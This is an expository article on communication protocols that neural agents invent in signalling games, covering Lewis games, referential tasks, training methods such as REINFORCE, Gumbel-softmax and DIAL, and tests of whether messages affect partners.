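# Communication protocols invented by AI agents trained without human language

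## What does it mean for artificial agents to invent a protocol?

An emergent protocol, also called an emergent language, is a signalling system that artificial agents develop while training on a shared task, without being told what any signal means. The agents are usually neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers to increase the agents' reward, which depends on whether they complete the task together. One agent can send symbols to another. These symbols are meaningless at first, but by the end of a successful run they carry information the other agent needs. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, reviewed 181 publications on the subject. Whether these protocols contain concepts that a person could recognise and translate is still an open question.

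### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest form of the problem long before these networks existed. His book *Convention* (1969) tried to explain how words can have meanings by convention although no one ever met to agree on them. In his game, a sender sees the state of the world but can only send a signal. A receiver, who sees the signal but not the state, must then choose an act. Each state has one right act, and both players gain when the receiver picks it.

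*Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) lays out the parts of Lewis's model using his own example, Paul Revere's lantern code. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British army is coming by land and two if it is coming by sea, and Revere prepares the defence to match. The sexton's rule maps states to signals, and Revere's rule maps signals to acts. Together the two rules map states to acts, and the payoff depends only on this combined mapping.

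Experiments with artificial agents use the same structure and add a few terms. The referent is what a message is about, such as a state, an object, or an image. A symbol is one discrete token, a message is a sequence of one or more symbols, and the vocabulary is the set of symbols available.

The smallest interesting case has two equally likely states, two signals (a and b) and two acts. A sender that always sends the same signal for a given state has four possible rules. A receiver that always responds to a given signal with the same act also has four, so there are sixteen pairs. The table gives the share of rounds in which each pair succeeds.

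| Sender's rule | a → act 1, b → act 2 | a → act 2, b → act 1 | always act 1 | always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state 1 → a, state 2 → b | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| state 1 → b, state 2 → a | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| always a | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| always b | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs always succeed, two always fail, and twelve succeed half the time. In all twelve, the receiver does the same act whatever the state, either because the signal never varies or because the receiver ignores it. In the two pairs that always fail, the sender and the receiver hold opposite codes. Skyrms (2008) points out in *Signals* that their signals are as informative as those of the pairs that always succeed, since anyone who saw the signal could work out both the state and the act.

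The two perfect pairs also use opposite codes and earn exactly the same. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note on Lewis's theory, observes that it does not matter which signal goes with which state, so long as the players share the assignment. Skyrms gives the general rule that relabeling the signals in the same way on both sides changes no payoff. This makes the meaning a convention in Lewis's sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), his definition requires some alternative regularity that people would have been equally content to follow had everyone else followed it. Reward favors working codes over broken ones, but accidents of early play determine which working code the players adopt.

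Reward can also leave players stuck with a code that fails to distinguish some states. If one state comes up 90 per cent of the time, a receiver that ignores every signal and always acts for that state is right 90 per cent of the time, and has little to gain from listening to a sender whose signals are still mostly random. With three equally likely states, players can fall into what Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, calls partial pooling. The sender uses one signal for both state 1 and state 2, and uses the other two signals interchangeably for state 3. The receiver has to guess between the first two states, so the pair succeeds two thirds of the time. In simulated evolution, 4.7 per cent of runs ended in partial pooling, although a small rate of random mutation was enough to get all of them out.

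Lewis's game can be played without the rationality and the many beliefs about one another that he gave his players, which seem a lot to ask of a neural network. Skyrms describes a version played with urns of coloured balls. The sender has one urn per state and draws a ball to pick a signal; the receiver has one urn per signal and draws a ball to pick an act. After a success, each player puts an extra ball of the drawn colour into the urn it came from. In the game with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this procedure provably arrives at a perfect code with probability one. In this literature, "invention" means only that a new code comes to exist because behaviour that happened to work became more frequent, which does not require any understanding of the problem.

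### The games that agents play

Most experiments use a descendant of Lewis's game known as the referential game, in which the receiver must pick the referent out of a set of candidates. The wrong candidates are distractors. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built an early version with photographs. A round went as follows:

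1. The program drew two of 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple or car, and one photograph of each.
2. The sender saw both photographs and knew which was the target.
3. The sender chose a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.
4. The receiver saw the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and pointed to one.
5. Both agents earned 1 if the receiver was right and 0 otherwise.

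The two networks shared no internal numbers, and that reward was their only feedback. In tests after training, they succeeded 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

*Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) describes a variant in which the sender sees only the referent and so cannot tailor the message to the distractors. The number of distractors also varies, from thousands to none, in which case the receiver has to judge whether the object in front of it is the one described.

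The distractors matter because the message only has to tell the referent apart from them. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 363 concepts with five candidates per round. When messages could be at most two symbols long, the sender used only 31 different messages, so each covered eleven or twelve concepts on average. This is partial pooling again, in a much larger game. The receiver was still right 92 per cent of the time, because two concepts with the same message seldom appeared in the same round. With messages of up to ten symbols, the pooling mostly disappeared. The sender used 355 messages, and success rose to 98.5 per cent.

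In a reconstruction game, the receiver sees no candidates and must rebuild the referent from the message alone, for instance by naming the object's shape, colour and style. Bailey and colleagues compare the pair of agents to an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an input and then restore it, except that here the compressed form is a string of symbols. The message must carry more information than in a referential game, because the receiver has to guess any property the sender leaves out. Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* that the reconstruction game in its usual form needs someone to define the object's attributes by hand, while the referential game does not and so can easily use photographs.

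In both of these games, communication is the whole task. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, separates them from tasks in which communication only helps with something else. The main examples are situated environments, where agents also move and act in a simulated world. Rita and colleagues describe environments in which a sender that sees the whole map directs a receiver that sees only its own surroundings, a group has to coordinate a joint task, or agents with partly conflicting interests share a space. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) built a simulated world in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* and gave agents goals that involved coloured landmarks and different types of action. The agents developed symbols for the colours and the actions. But when the world held only one landmark, or allowed only one type of action,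 no symbol for it appeared, because there was nothing to distinguish it from. A protocol records the distinctions that are useful in the agents' own world, which need not be the ones a human observer would list.

Most of the evidence comes from the simple games. Of the 34 main studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 21 use referential games, 9 use reconstruction games, 1 uses both, and only 3 use an interactive environment. Their survey focuses on whether messages have meaningful parts, which may favour small, tidy tasks, but they too consider the field's reliance on such tasks a weakness.

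### What the agents see, and how much they can say

Agents receive referents as either symbolic input or pixels. Symbolic input lists each object's attributes explicitly. *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) used 32 objects, one for each combination of eight colours and four shapes. Each object was a list of twelve numbers, eight for colour and four for shape, with a 1 marking its colour, a 1 marking its shape, and 0s elsewhere. Pixel input is an image, and the agents have to learn for themselves that objects vary in colour and shape. Of the 34 studies just mentioned, 18 used only symbolic input.

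The 2018 experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues compared agents given symbolic input with agents given raw images. The symbolic input described each concept with a list of 573 yes-or-no attributes written by people, such as having a tail or having wheels. Agents learned to communicate with both kinds of input, but with raw images they struggled to produce structured messages. A symbol for red is much better evidence that agents formed the concept if it arises from pixels, because agents with symbolic input have only labeled a category that the experimenter had already defined.

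The other limit is the number of different messages the channel allows, which is V^L for a vocabulary of V symbols and messages of exactly L positions. With 64 symbols and six positions, there are 64^6, or about 69 billion, possible messages. Li and Bowling's agents had 8 symbols and two positions, which gives 64 messages for 32 objects.

Even in this toy channel, the reward does little to determine which code the agents invent. A perfect code needs a different message for every object. If the sender uses only one message per object, there are 64!/32! ways to assign them, or roughly 5 × 10^53, and all of them earn the same perfect score. A person would find it easiest to read a code in which one position always gives the colour and the other always gives the shape, but only about 135 million of the codes work this way. If agents do arrive at a readable code, something other than the reward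 has led them to it, whether the design of the networks, the course of training, or the limits on the channel. Rita and colleagues expect a small vocabulary and short messages to force better compression, and therefore more structure.

Most channels have been narrow. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, report that only one of eight environments in their earlier survey had a vocabulary above 70 symbols. When they searched for protocols that statistically resemble human languages, vocabularies of 1,000 to 10,000 symbols gave the best results.

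### From language evolution to deep learning

For decades this work was part of the study of human origins. No record survives of the stages between animal calls and full language, so researchers simulated them. They used simple, largely hand-made agents and designed each simulation to study a narrow question. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) gives the example of John Batali's 1998 simulations. A sender network received a binary string that stood for a short phrase such as "you smile" and turned it into a string of characters. A receiver network then had to recover the meaning from those characters. Batali wanted to know whether the characters would mirror the grammar of the phrase, and they did.

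Bailey and colleagues date the first uses of deep learning in the field to the work of Jakob Foerster and colleagues in 2016, and Peters and colleagues find an upsurge between 2016 and 2018. The new agents were built from general-purpose components that could process photographs and handle thousands of referents. Researchers' aims widened from explaining human language to include building machines that cooperate with each other and with people. The basic experiment has changed less than the rest of AI. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) still describes the typical set-up as a cooperative task, a small vocabulary and no supervision of what the messages contain.

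### What "without human language" means

Agents trained without human language read no text and see no captions, and their symbols have no meaning when training starts. The words that agents utter in the figures of Mordatch and Abbeel's paper are labels that the researchers added for their own convenience and did not use in training.

Training agents without human language does not rule out every human influence. People choose the task, the reward and often the list of attributes. In the photograph game of 2016, the images first passed through a vision network already trained to sort pictures into categories named by people, so some human concepts may have reached the agents that way.

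Agents built on large language models fall outside the definition. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), such agents must invent codes from a few letters under the instruction "No natural language", but the ban covers only the messages they send each other. In one sample reply, the sender explains in English which code stands for the small red circle, so the agents had the concepts before the game began and only had to agree on labels for them.

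Readability matters because agents can score well on a task without anyone knowing what they have told each other. If they coordinate in a code of their own, people have to translate it to find out what the agents know. Lazaridou and Baroni liken this work to linguistic fieldwork among "an alien race", where even dividing a message into words is guesswork and a symbol's meaning may change with context. Builders of practical systems tend to avoid the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls emergent protocols typically undesirable among language-model agents, because people want messages they can read. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) holds that the interpretation of such protocols has not yet been studied extensively. Better methods might still not make every message translatable, because a symbol may group referents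 by a property that matters in the game but has no name in any human language.

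## How do agents learn to communicate from reward alone?

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. The training program measures a network's error, calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's internal numbers, or weights, would affect that error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The gradient is the list of these effects. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing it, starts at the error and moves backward through the network layer by layer. This works only if every step between a weight and the error is smooth.

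The sender's choice of symbol is discrete. The sender computes a score for each symbol, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With two symbols a and b, the probability of a is e^(z_a) / (e^(z_a) + e^(z_b)), where z_a and z_b are the logits. The program then draws one symbol at random with these probabilities. A tiny change in a weight might raise the probability of a from 0.500 to 0.501, but the message is still either a or b, so the receiver's error almost never changes and backpropagation has no slope to follow back to the sender. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, note that the receiver is comparatively easy to train because everything between reading the message and making a choice is smooth.

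The agents also have to learn from a partner that is changing. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) explains that a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly. If the receiver gets it wrong, the sender becomes less likely to send that message again. Rewards therefore stay rare until sending and interpreting happen to match. Programs that train a single agent often store past rounds and reuse them, but Foerster and colleagues had to switch this off because the stored rounds recorded how a partner used to behave.

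### Learning from reward: REINFORCE

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, needs no slope through the message. The sender tries a message, and the program makes that message more likely in proportion to the reward that follows:

Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(m | x)

Here, x is what the sender observed, m is the message it drew, and π(m | x) is the probability it gave that message. R is the reward, η is the step size, and Δθ is the change in the sender's weights θ. Rita and colleagues use the same rule for the receiver, with the receiver's action in place of the message. The logarithm corrects for the sender trying likely messages more often than unlikely ones. Averaged over many rounds, the updates point in the direction that most increases the expected reward.

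In the two-state game from earlier, the weights can be the logits themselves. In state 1 both logits start at 0, so the sender picks a or b with probability 0.50 each. By chance, the sender picks a and the receiver chooses the right act, so both earn 1. The slope of log π(a) is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 with respect to a's logit and −0.50 with respect to b's. With a step size of 1, the logits become 0.50 and −0.50, and the probability of sending a in state 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.73. A second rewarded a raises it to 0.82, and a third to 0.87.

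The first of these rewards also changes the receiver, which now responds to a with act 1 with probability 0.73. This affects state 2, even though that state has not come up yet. In state 2, sending a would now succeed only 27 per cent of the time, while sending b would still succeed 50 per cent of the time, so reward will tend to favour b. When the receiver gets b, the state is now about 65 per cent likely to be 2, so reward will tend to favour act 2. One lucky guess in state 1 has therefore made one code more likely than the other for both states. Later luck can still reverse this, but each success makes the alternatives rarer, and a sender that hardly ever tries b in state 1 has little chance to learn that b might have worked as well. If the first lucky message had been b, the same arithmetic would have favoured the opposite code.

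In practice, programs usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as its recent average. If the pair has been succeeding half the time, a success then counts as +0.5 and a failure as −0.5. One failure then lowers the chance of repeating the message from 0.50 to 0.38. Baselines make the updates less erratic without changing their average direction. Rita and colleagues also recommend a term that keeps the probabilities spread out, so that the agents do not settle too early on a poor code.

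The updates are still noisy, and longer messages make them noisier. Havrylov and Titov used a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols and messages of up to 14 positions, which allows 10^56 messages of full length. A sender can try only a minute fraction of them. Each message also receives only a single reward. The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, so a success reinforces every symbol in it, including any that made no difference to the receiver. A symbol's regular appearance is therefore weak evidence that it means anything (the next section describes tests for this).

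There is a partial remedy for games in which the receiver makes only one choice. The receiver learns by ordinary backpropagation, since the program has the right answer, and only the sender uses REINFORCE. *EGG* (2019), which describes a software toolkit for these experiments, calls this a hybrid approach. Large games may also need a standard technique for stabilising reinforcement learning. Bailey and colleagues cite a referential game with over 1,000 distractors in which agents trained with the hybrid approach reached only 76 per cent accuracy on new referents. Adding the stabilising technique raised accuracy above 98 per cent.

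### Passing a gradient through a discrete message

The main alternative is the straight-through Gumbel-softmax method, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced for neural networks in general. The receiver still gets a single discrete symbol, but the program computes the sender's gradient as if the message had been a smooth blend of symbols. For each symbol in a message, it works as follows:

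1. The program adds a random number g_k, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each symbol's probability p_k.
2. The sender sends the symbol with the largest total. This rule picks each symbol exactly as often as its probability requires.
3. To compute the gradient, the program replaces "pick the largest" with a softmax, w_k = exp((log p_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ). The values w_k form the blend, and τ is a setting called the temperature.
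4. The receiver's error then passes back through the blend to the sender's weights.

Suppose a and b each have probability 0.50 and the random numbers are 0.8 and 0.1. The sender sends a. At a temperature of 1, the gradient comes from a blend of 67 per cent a and 33 per cent b. At a temperature of 0.1, the blend is 99.9 per cent a, which is much closer to what the receiver got. But lowering the temperature also makes the gradient more erratic. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between low bias and high variance.

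The method assumes that the gradient of the blend is a good substitute for the gradient of the choice, which strictly speaking has none. Havrylov and Titov tested this in a referential game with photographs and 127 distractors. After 400 updates, the approximate gradient was within 90 degrees of an estimate of the true one more than 99 per cent of the time, which is close enough for small steps to reduce the error. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates to converge, and did better only when messages were one symbol long.

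*Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019), a thesis, reports a similar advantage for Gumbel-softmax. In a game where the receiver had to choose among candidates, agents succeeded 100 per cent of the time with Gumbel-softmax and 76 per cent with REINFORCE. In the thesis's other game, they succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time with Gumbel-softmax and 89.9 per cent with REINFORCE. A better baseline raised the REINFORCE figure to 98.7 per cent, so part of the method's disadvantage comes from how researchers set it up. Of the 34 studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 16 use straight-through Gumbel-softmax, 11 use REINFORCE, and 4 use the hybrid.

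A protocol is easier to read if the receiver gets real symbols throughout training. Havrylov and Titov also tried sending the blend itself, which can carry far more information than one symbol. When they switched to discrete symbols for testing, success fell by up to 20 per cent. The agents had been communicating partly through the proportions of the blend, which a transcript of the most likely symbols would have left out. The straight-through version avoids this problem, but as messages grew longer, its senders used a wider variety of them than REINFORCE senders did. They apparently used several messages for the same content, so a dictionary of the protocol would need many entries for one meaning.

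### RIAL and DIAL

Foerster and colleagues compared learning from reward with learning from the receiver's gradient in tasks where agents also act. Their first method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats a message as one more action. Each agent uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward from each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that 5 per cent of the time it chooses at random. The program then corrects the estimate based on what happened. Each agent learns about its messages only from the rewards that follow them.

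In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the sender's message during training is a real number that goes directly into the receiver's network. When the receiver misjudges the value of an action, backpropagation carries the error back through the receiver's network and into the sender's, adjusting the message in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the program disconnects the networks and rounds each message to a single bit, 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise.

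A small example from the paper shows why this helps. The sender and the receiver each see a random bit, the sender sends one bit, and the receiver picks one of two actions. The reward is +1 if the two observed bits and the action add up to an even number, and −1 otherwise. Until the agents share a code, each message is followed by +1 and −1 equally often, so its average reward is zero and a RIAL sender has no reason to prefer either message. In DIAL, the sender's correction also depends on what the receiver saw and did in each round, so the corrections do not cancel out.

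The researchers' first full task was a riddle about prisoners and a light switch. Each day a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner sees whether the bulb is on, may turn it on or off, and may declare that every prisoner has now visited the room. A correct declaration earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns -1. The prisoners can communicate only through the bulb, which carries one bit. In the version with four prisoners and ten days, a single prisoner has 4^88,572 possible policies.

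With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. DIAL was considerably faster when the prisoners used copies of one network (parameter sharing). With four prisoners, DIAL with parameter sharing again did best, while RIAL without it did no better than agents that could not communicate. Parameter sharing makes agreement easier because any change in how one agent sends messages also changes the network that its partners use to interpret them.

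The other two tasks used images of handwritten digits:

- In the first, each agent saw a red or green digit and could send one bit. The bit could give the digit's colour or whether it was odd or even, and the reward for odd-or-even was larger. DIAL did substantially better than RIAL, which wavered among inferior codes.
- In the second, each agent had to name the other's digit after exchanging four bits, one at a time. Four bits allow 16 messages for the 10 digits, but the only reward came at the end. DIAL reached optimal performance and RIAL failed to learn.

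Some of DIAL's codes were easy to read. From 1,000 episodes of the three-prisoner game, the researchers extracted a decision tree in which, after the second day, the bulb showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited. For the four-bit game, they could list which bit the sender sent at each step for each digit. But these cases were favourable because there were very few possible messages and the researchers already knew which facts were useful.

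### Why noise makes messages discrete

DIAL agents send each other real numbers during training but only bits afterward, so they must not learn to rely on fine differences between numbers. Foerster and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to each message during training and then passing the result through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The noise had a standard deviation of 2 in most experiments.

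The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If the sender outputs 0, noise of plus or minus 2 moves the received value anywhere between 0.12 and 0.88. If the sender outputs 8, the same noise moves it only between 0.998 and 0.99995. The sender can therefore communicate reliably only with numbers far from zero. In the switch riddle, agents trained without noise sent messages that clustered around the middle, while agents trained with noise sent messages that split into two groups, one for each value of the bit they would later become.

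When the channel has too little noise, agents can pack extra information into the exact value of a message, which the paper calls over-encoding. The researchers repeated the four-bit digit game with a noise level of 0.5 and varied the number of bits. With four bits, rounding the messages after training did not reduce performance. With only one bit, which cannot distinguish ten digits, performance after rounding fell to about 0.7 of its level in training, because rounding destroyed the extra information the agents had used to gain reward. The discreteness of a DIAL protocol therefore comes from the channel and does not show that the agents have divided the world into categories.

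*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning* (Vanneste, Vanneste et al., 2023) found that noise has both benefits and drawbacks. In its main game, each agent received a number and the group had to decide whether all the numbers matched. With five agents and 256 possible numbers, a straight-through method without noise came close to the maximum score after 5,000 training iterations. The noisy methods began to improve only after 15,000 iterations, once their outputs had grown large enough to stand out from the noise.

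The result was different in a simpler version with two possible numbers, where the channel flipped a random bit half the time. There the noiseless method failed, and its agents sent the same messages for both numbers. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise helped the other agents explore. Those agents found codes that mostly survived an error, just as 000 and 111 remain distinguishable after any one bit flips. Anyone who assumed that each bit in such a code described a separate feature would misread it.

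### CommNet's continuous vectors

Another approach is to give up discrete messages altogether. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, built CommNet, in which agents exchange lists of real numbers, or vectors, both during training and afterwards. Messages of this kind are sometimes called neuralese. At each communication step, every agent receives the average of the other agents' internal states:

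c_j = (1/(J − 1)) · Σ_(k≠j) h_k

J is the number of agents, h_k is the internal state of agent k, and c_j is what agent j receives. Averaging is differentiable, so backpropagation runs through the whole group as if it were one network.

In one task, the program drew five agents from a pool of 500. Each knew only its own identity number, and the aim was for all five to pull different levers. Random choices would cover 67 per cent of the levers on average. CommNet agents trained on reward covered 94 per cent, while agents that could not communicate covered 59 per cent. In another task, cars that could see only the squares next to them had to cross a junction without colliding. Cars using the best version of CommNet collided in 1.6 per cent of runs, compared with 8.4 per cent for those that communicated with discrete symbols and 9.4 per cent for those that could not communicate.

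That comparison does not isolate the effect of continuous messages, because the agents with discrete symbols learned to use them by reinforcement, while CommNet's agents learned their messages by backpropagation. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of message within one architecture that could learn end to end. In a game where four predators had to hunt together, agents did as well with discrete 32-bit messages as with continuous ones.

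Continuous messages are harder to interpret because they have no symbols to count or look up. Sukhbaatar and colleagues made some progress by plotting the vectors from the junction task. Many were close to zero, as if the car had stayed silent, and others formed distinct clusters. The researchers then ran the simulation with just two cars and recorded the vectors whenever one of them braked. Vectors from three of the clusters consistently came from cars at particular places and coincided with the other car braking where a collision was possible. These clusters therefore roughly mean something like "I am here, so give way", but finding that meaning took an experiment, and it accounts for only some of the messages.

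Discrete messages can also be hard for people to read. A 32-bit message has about four billion possible values, far more than anyone could learn. Li and colleagues tested whether a person could interpret 4-bit messages, which have only 16. They made a map that grouped similar past observations and coloured each one by the message an agent had sent. A person used the map to choose messages on behalf of one predator. The predators did slightly worse than when the trained agent chose, but better than with random messages. The person could choose messages by matching situations to colours, without needing to know what any message meant.

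### What the objectives leave out

REINFORCE and RIAL adjust messages according to the reward that follows. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, DIAL and CommNet use more than reward, because the receiver's errors directly change what the sender sends. Rita and colleagues consider this less realistic as a model of language, since the exact error passes between the agents "as if they were mentally connected". Bailey and colleagues similarly point out that the sender and receiver can be viewed as parts of one large network. On that view, a message is much like any other internal signal, and the sender's code adapts to the receiver it trained with.

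None of these objectives refers to a human reader. The reward and the receiver's error are the same for a readable code and an unreadable one if both work equally well. Bailey and colleagues find no clear evidence that either REINFORCE or straight-through Gumbel-softmax is better at producing messages with meaningful parts, and researchers have obtained such messages with both. Researchers often leave the human reader out deliberately. Rita and colleagues advise rewarding only successful communication, and not language-like structure directly, so that any structure that appears comes from the task.

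## How can one tell whether the messages do anything?

A symbol can appear regularly in a protocol without affecting any agent. Researchers therefore need to know whether the sender's messages depend on what it sees or does (positive signalling) and whether the receiver acts on them (positive listening). Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) used these terms in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, and trained agents that showed positive signalling with almost no positive listening.

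### Signalling and listening

An agent shows positive signalling if the messages it sends are statistically dependent on its observations or on its actions. It shows positive listening if another agent can send it some message m for which

‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0

Here π(o, m) is the receiver's behaviour when it observes o and receives m, and 0 is a blank message made of zeros. The bars stand for the distance between the resulting courses of play. Lowe and colleagues admit that most agents with a channel will meet both definitions to some degree, and *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand". A receiver that never received a blank message in training could pass the test by reacting to the blank while treating all real messages alike, so comparing two real messages is a stricter test.

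The usual measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ_a Σ_m p(a, m) · log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ]

The mutual information between a message and the sender's action is the amount by which the message reduces uncertainty about what the sender will do. It is 0 if the two are unrelated. With two equally likely actions, it reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, if the message always reveals the action.

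Lowe and colleagues show that the same formula can fail to detect listening when the receiver's action replaces the sender's. Suppose the sender always announces its move truthfully and the receiver always picks the best reply, but the best reply to "I will play 1" is action 1 in half the games and action 2 in the other half. Across all games, the receiver's actions look unrelated to the messages, even though it used every message.

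Their alternative, the causal influence of communication, is calculated separately for each game. The program holds the situation fixed, gives the receiver every possible message in turn, and records the probability of each action. It then applies the mutual-information formula to these probabilities, weighting each message by how likely the sender was to send it, and averages the results over many games. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues developed a closely related measure at about the same time in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

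### Announcements that no one used

Lowe and colleagues used REINFORCE to train pairs of agents on matrix games, in which each player has a table of its rewards for every combination of actions. The agents had partly different interests, and both saw both tables. Each sent one message, in random order, and then they acted simultaneously. The tables were 2×2, 4×4 or 8×8, with 4, 6 or 10 possible messages.

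When the payoff table stayed the same throughout training, the agents did not learn to communicate. Each settled on one action or, in games of pure conflict, cycled through its actions. The researchers then drew new random payoffs every round, so that each agent would be less sure what the other was going to do. With this change, the agents seemed to communicate. In 2×2 games, speaker consistency was 0.187, compared with 0.001 for random messages, and plots of the learned behaviour showed one agent clearly signalling its next action. On their own, these results would suggest that the agents were announcing their moves to coordinate.

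The causal test contradicted this. The measured influence was within 2 per cent of its minimum in 89.3 per cent of 2×2 games, 97.9 per cent of 4×4 games and 99.9 per cent of 8×8 games. Influence is at its minimum when changing the message has no effect on the partner's action.

Those minimum values are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, although the formula as printed gives 0 for a message with no effect. They equal ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, the logarithms of the number of possible messages, so the reported figures seem to include a constant that depends only on the size of the vocabulary. Without it, average influence was about 0.022 in 2×2 games (where the maximum possible is 0.69), 0.005 in 4×4 games and zero to three decimal places in 8×8 games. Influence therefore shrank as the games got larger, even though the reported figures rose.

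In a second test, the researchers scrambled the channel throughout training. Whatever an agent sent, its partner received a random message instead, so nothing an agent "said" could ever affect its reward. Speaker consistency hardly changed:

| Training set-up | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
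| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

A value of 0.202 is not small, since a two-symbol code that matched the sender's action about 81 per cent of the time would score roughly the same. Yet average reward was nearly the same with the ordinary channel (1.43) and the scrambled one (1.42).

The last two rows point to the cause. Each agent used one network with two outputs, one for actions and one for messages, and both outputs read from the same internal layer. To choose actions well, the network has to represent situations that call for action 1 differently in that layer from those that call for action 2. This difference then affects the messages, whether or not that is useful. Even if the message output's weights are random and untrained, some symbols will usually be more common before action 1 and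 others before action 2. When the researchers used a separate network for messages, most of the pattern disappeared.

The receivers could still have used these accidental announcements, but they had little reason to because they could already see the payoffs. Lowe and colleagues trained separate networks to predict an agent's action and found that leaving out its message barely reduced their accuracy. The same false signalling appeared when agents played repeatedly, remembered the last five rounds and learned with a different algorithm.

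Someone translating the protocol by matching symbols to actions would have concluded that these symbols meant "I am about to play 1", and could have used that translation to predict moves better than chance. But the agents did not use the symbols to tell each other this. Lowe and colleagues expect this failure to be possible wherever messages and actions share layers, as they often do, but they do not claim that it is common.

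### What a change in reward can show

In a referential game, success is good evidence of communication because the receiver does not know which candidate is the target and can beat chance only by using the message. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that success is no longer good evidence in more complex environments, where communication is only an aid to some other task.

Reward is a less precise guide when agents act in an environment as well as communicate. If agents trained with a channel get more reward than agents trained without one, they are probably passing some information. But if agents trained by one method get more reward than agents trained by another, the better method may only have taught them to act better. Equal reward with and without a channel does not prove that the messages are unused, since agents without a channel may reach the same score through a fixed convention about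 who does what.

Many researchers take a trained pair of agents, cut the channel and see whether reward falls. Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on this test, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs. If a receiver has always had a message and now gets zeros, its behaviour may break down even if the messages contained nothing useful. It is fairer to compare the pair with agents trained from scratch without a channel.

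*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. Its agents jointly control simulated bodies and learn partly by imagining future play. In some runs, they used messages when imagining but not when acting. Reward fell from 2,527 to 982 on a running task but did not fall on one four-legged body. The paper acknowledges that the experiment removed messages only when the agents acted, and that finding out whether the task requires messages would mean training a model without them.

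*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* uses a better-controlled test. It replaces incoming messages with a designated silence token and pairs agents with partners they did not train with. If messages help only between agents that trained together, the benefit is unlikely to come from merely receiving a signal of any kind.

Agents may still communicate after the channel is cut. Jaques and colleagues describe an agent that moved only when it was pursuing an apple, so its movements revealed apples that a neighbour could not see. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) studied a game in which two agents took turns and either could end the round. With the channel blocked, agents that had a memory signalled crudely through their choice to stop or continue.

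### Choosing a replacement message

Bouchacourt and Baroni's game is also a good example of messages that mattered. One agent saw a fruit and the other saw two tools. They exchanged single symbols from a vocabulary of ten until one of them picked a tool, and both earned a reward of 1 if it was the better tool for that fruit. Agents with no memory were right 96.9 per cent of the time with a channel and 84.8 per cent without one. They could do this well without a channel because some tools are useful for most fruits.

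To check that the messages explained the gain, the researchers compared the receiver's response to the real message with its average response to messages drawn uniformly at random. They counted a game as two-way communication if each agent clearly influenced the other at least once. This happened in 88 per cent of games with the channel and in 1.4 per cent of games without it, where a fixed dummy message took the place of the real one.

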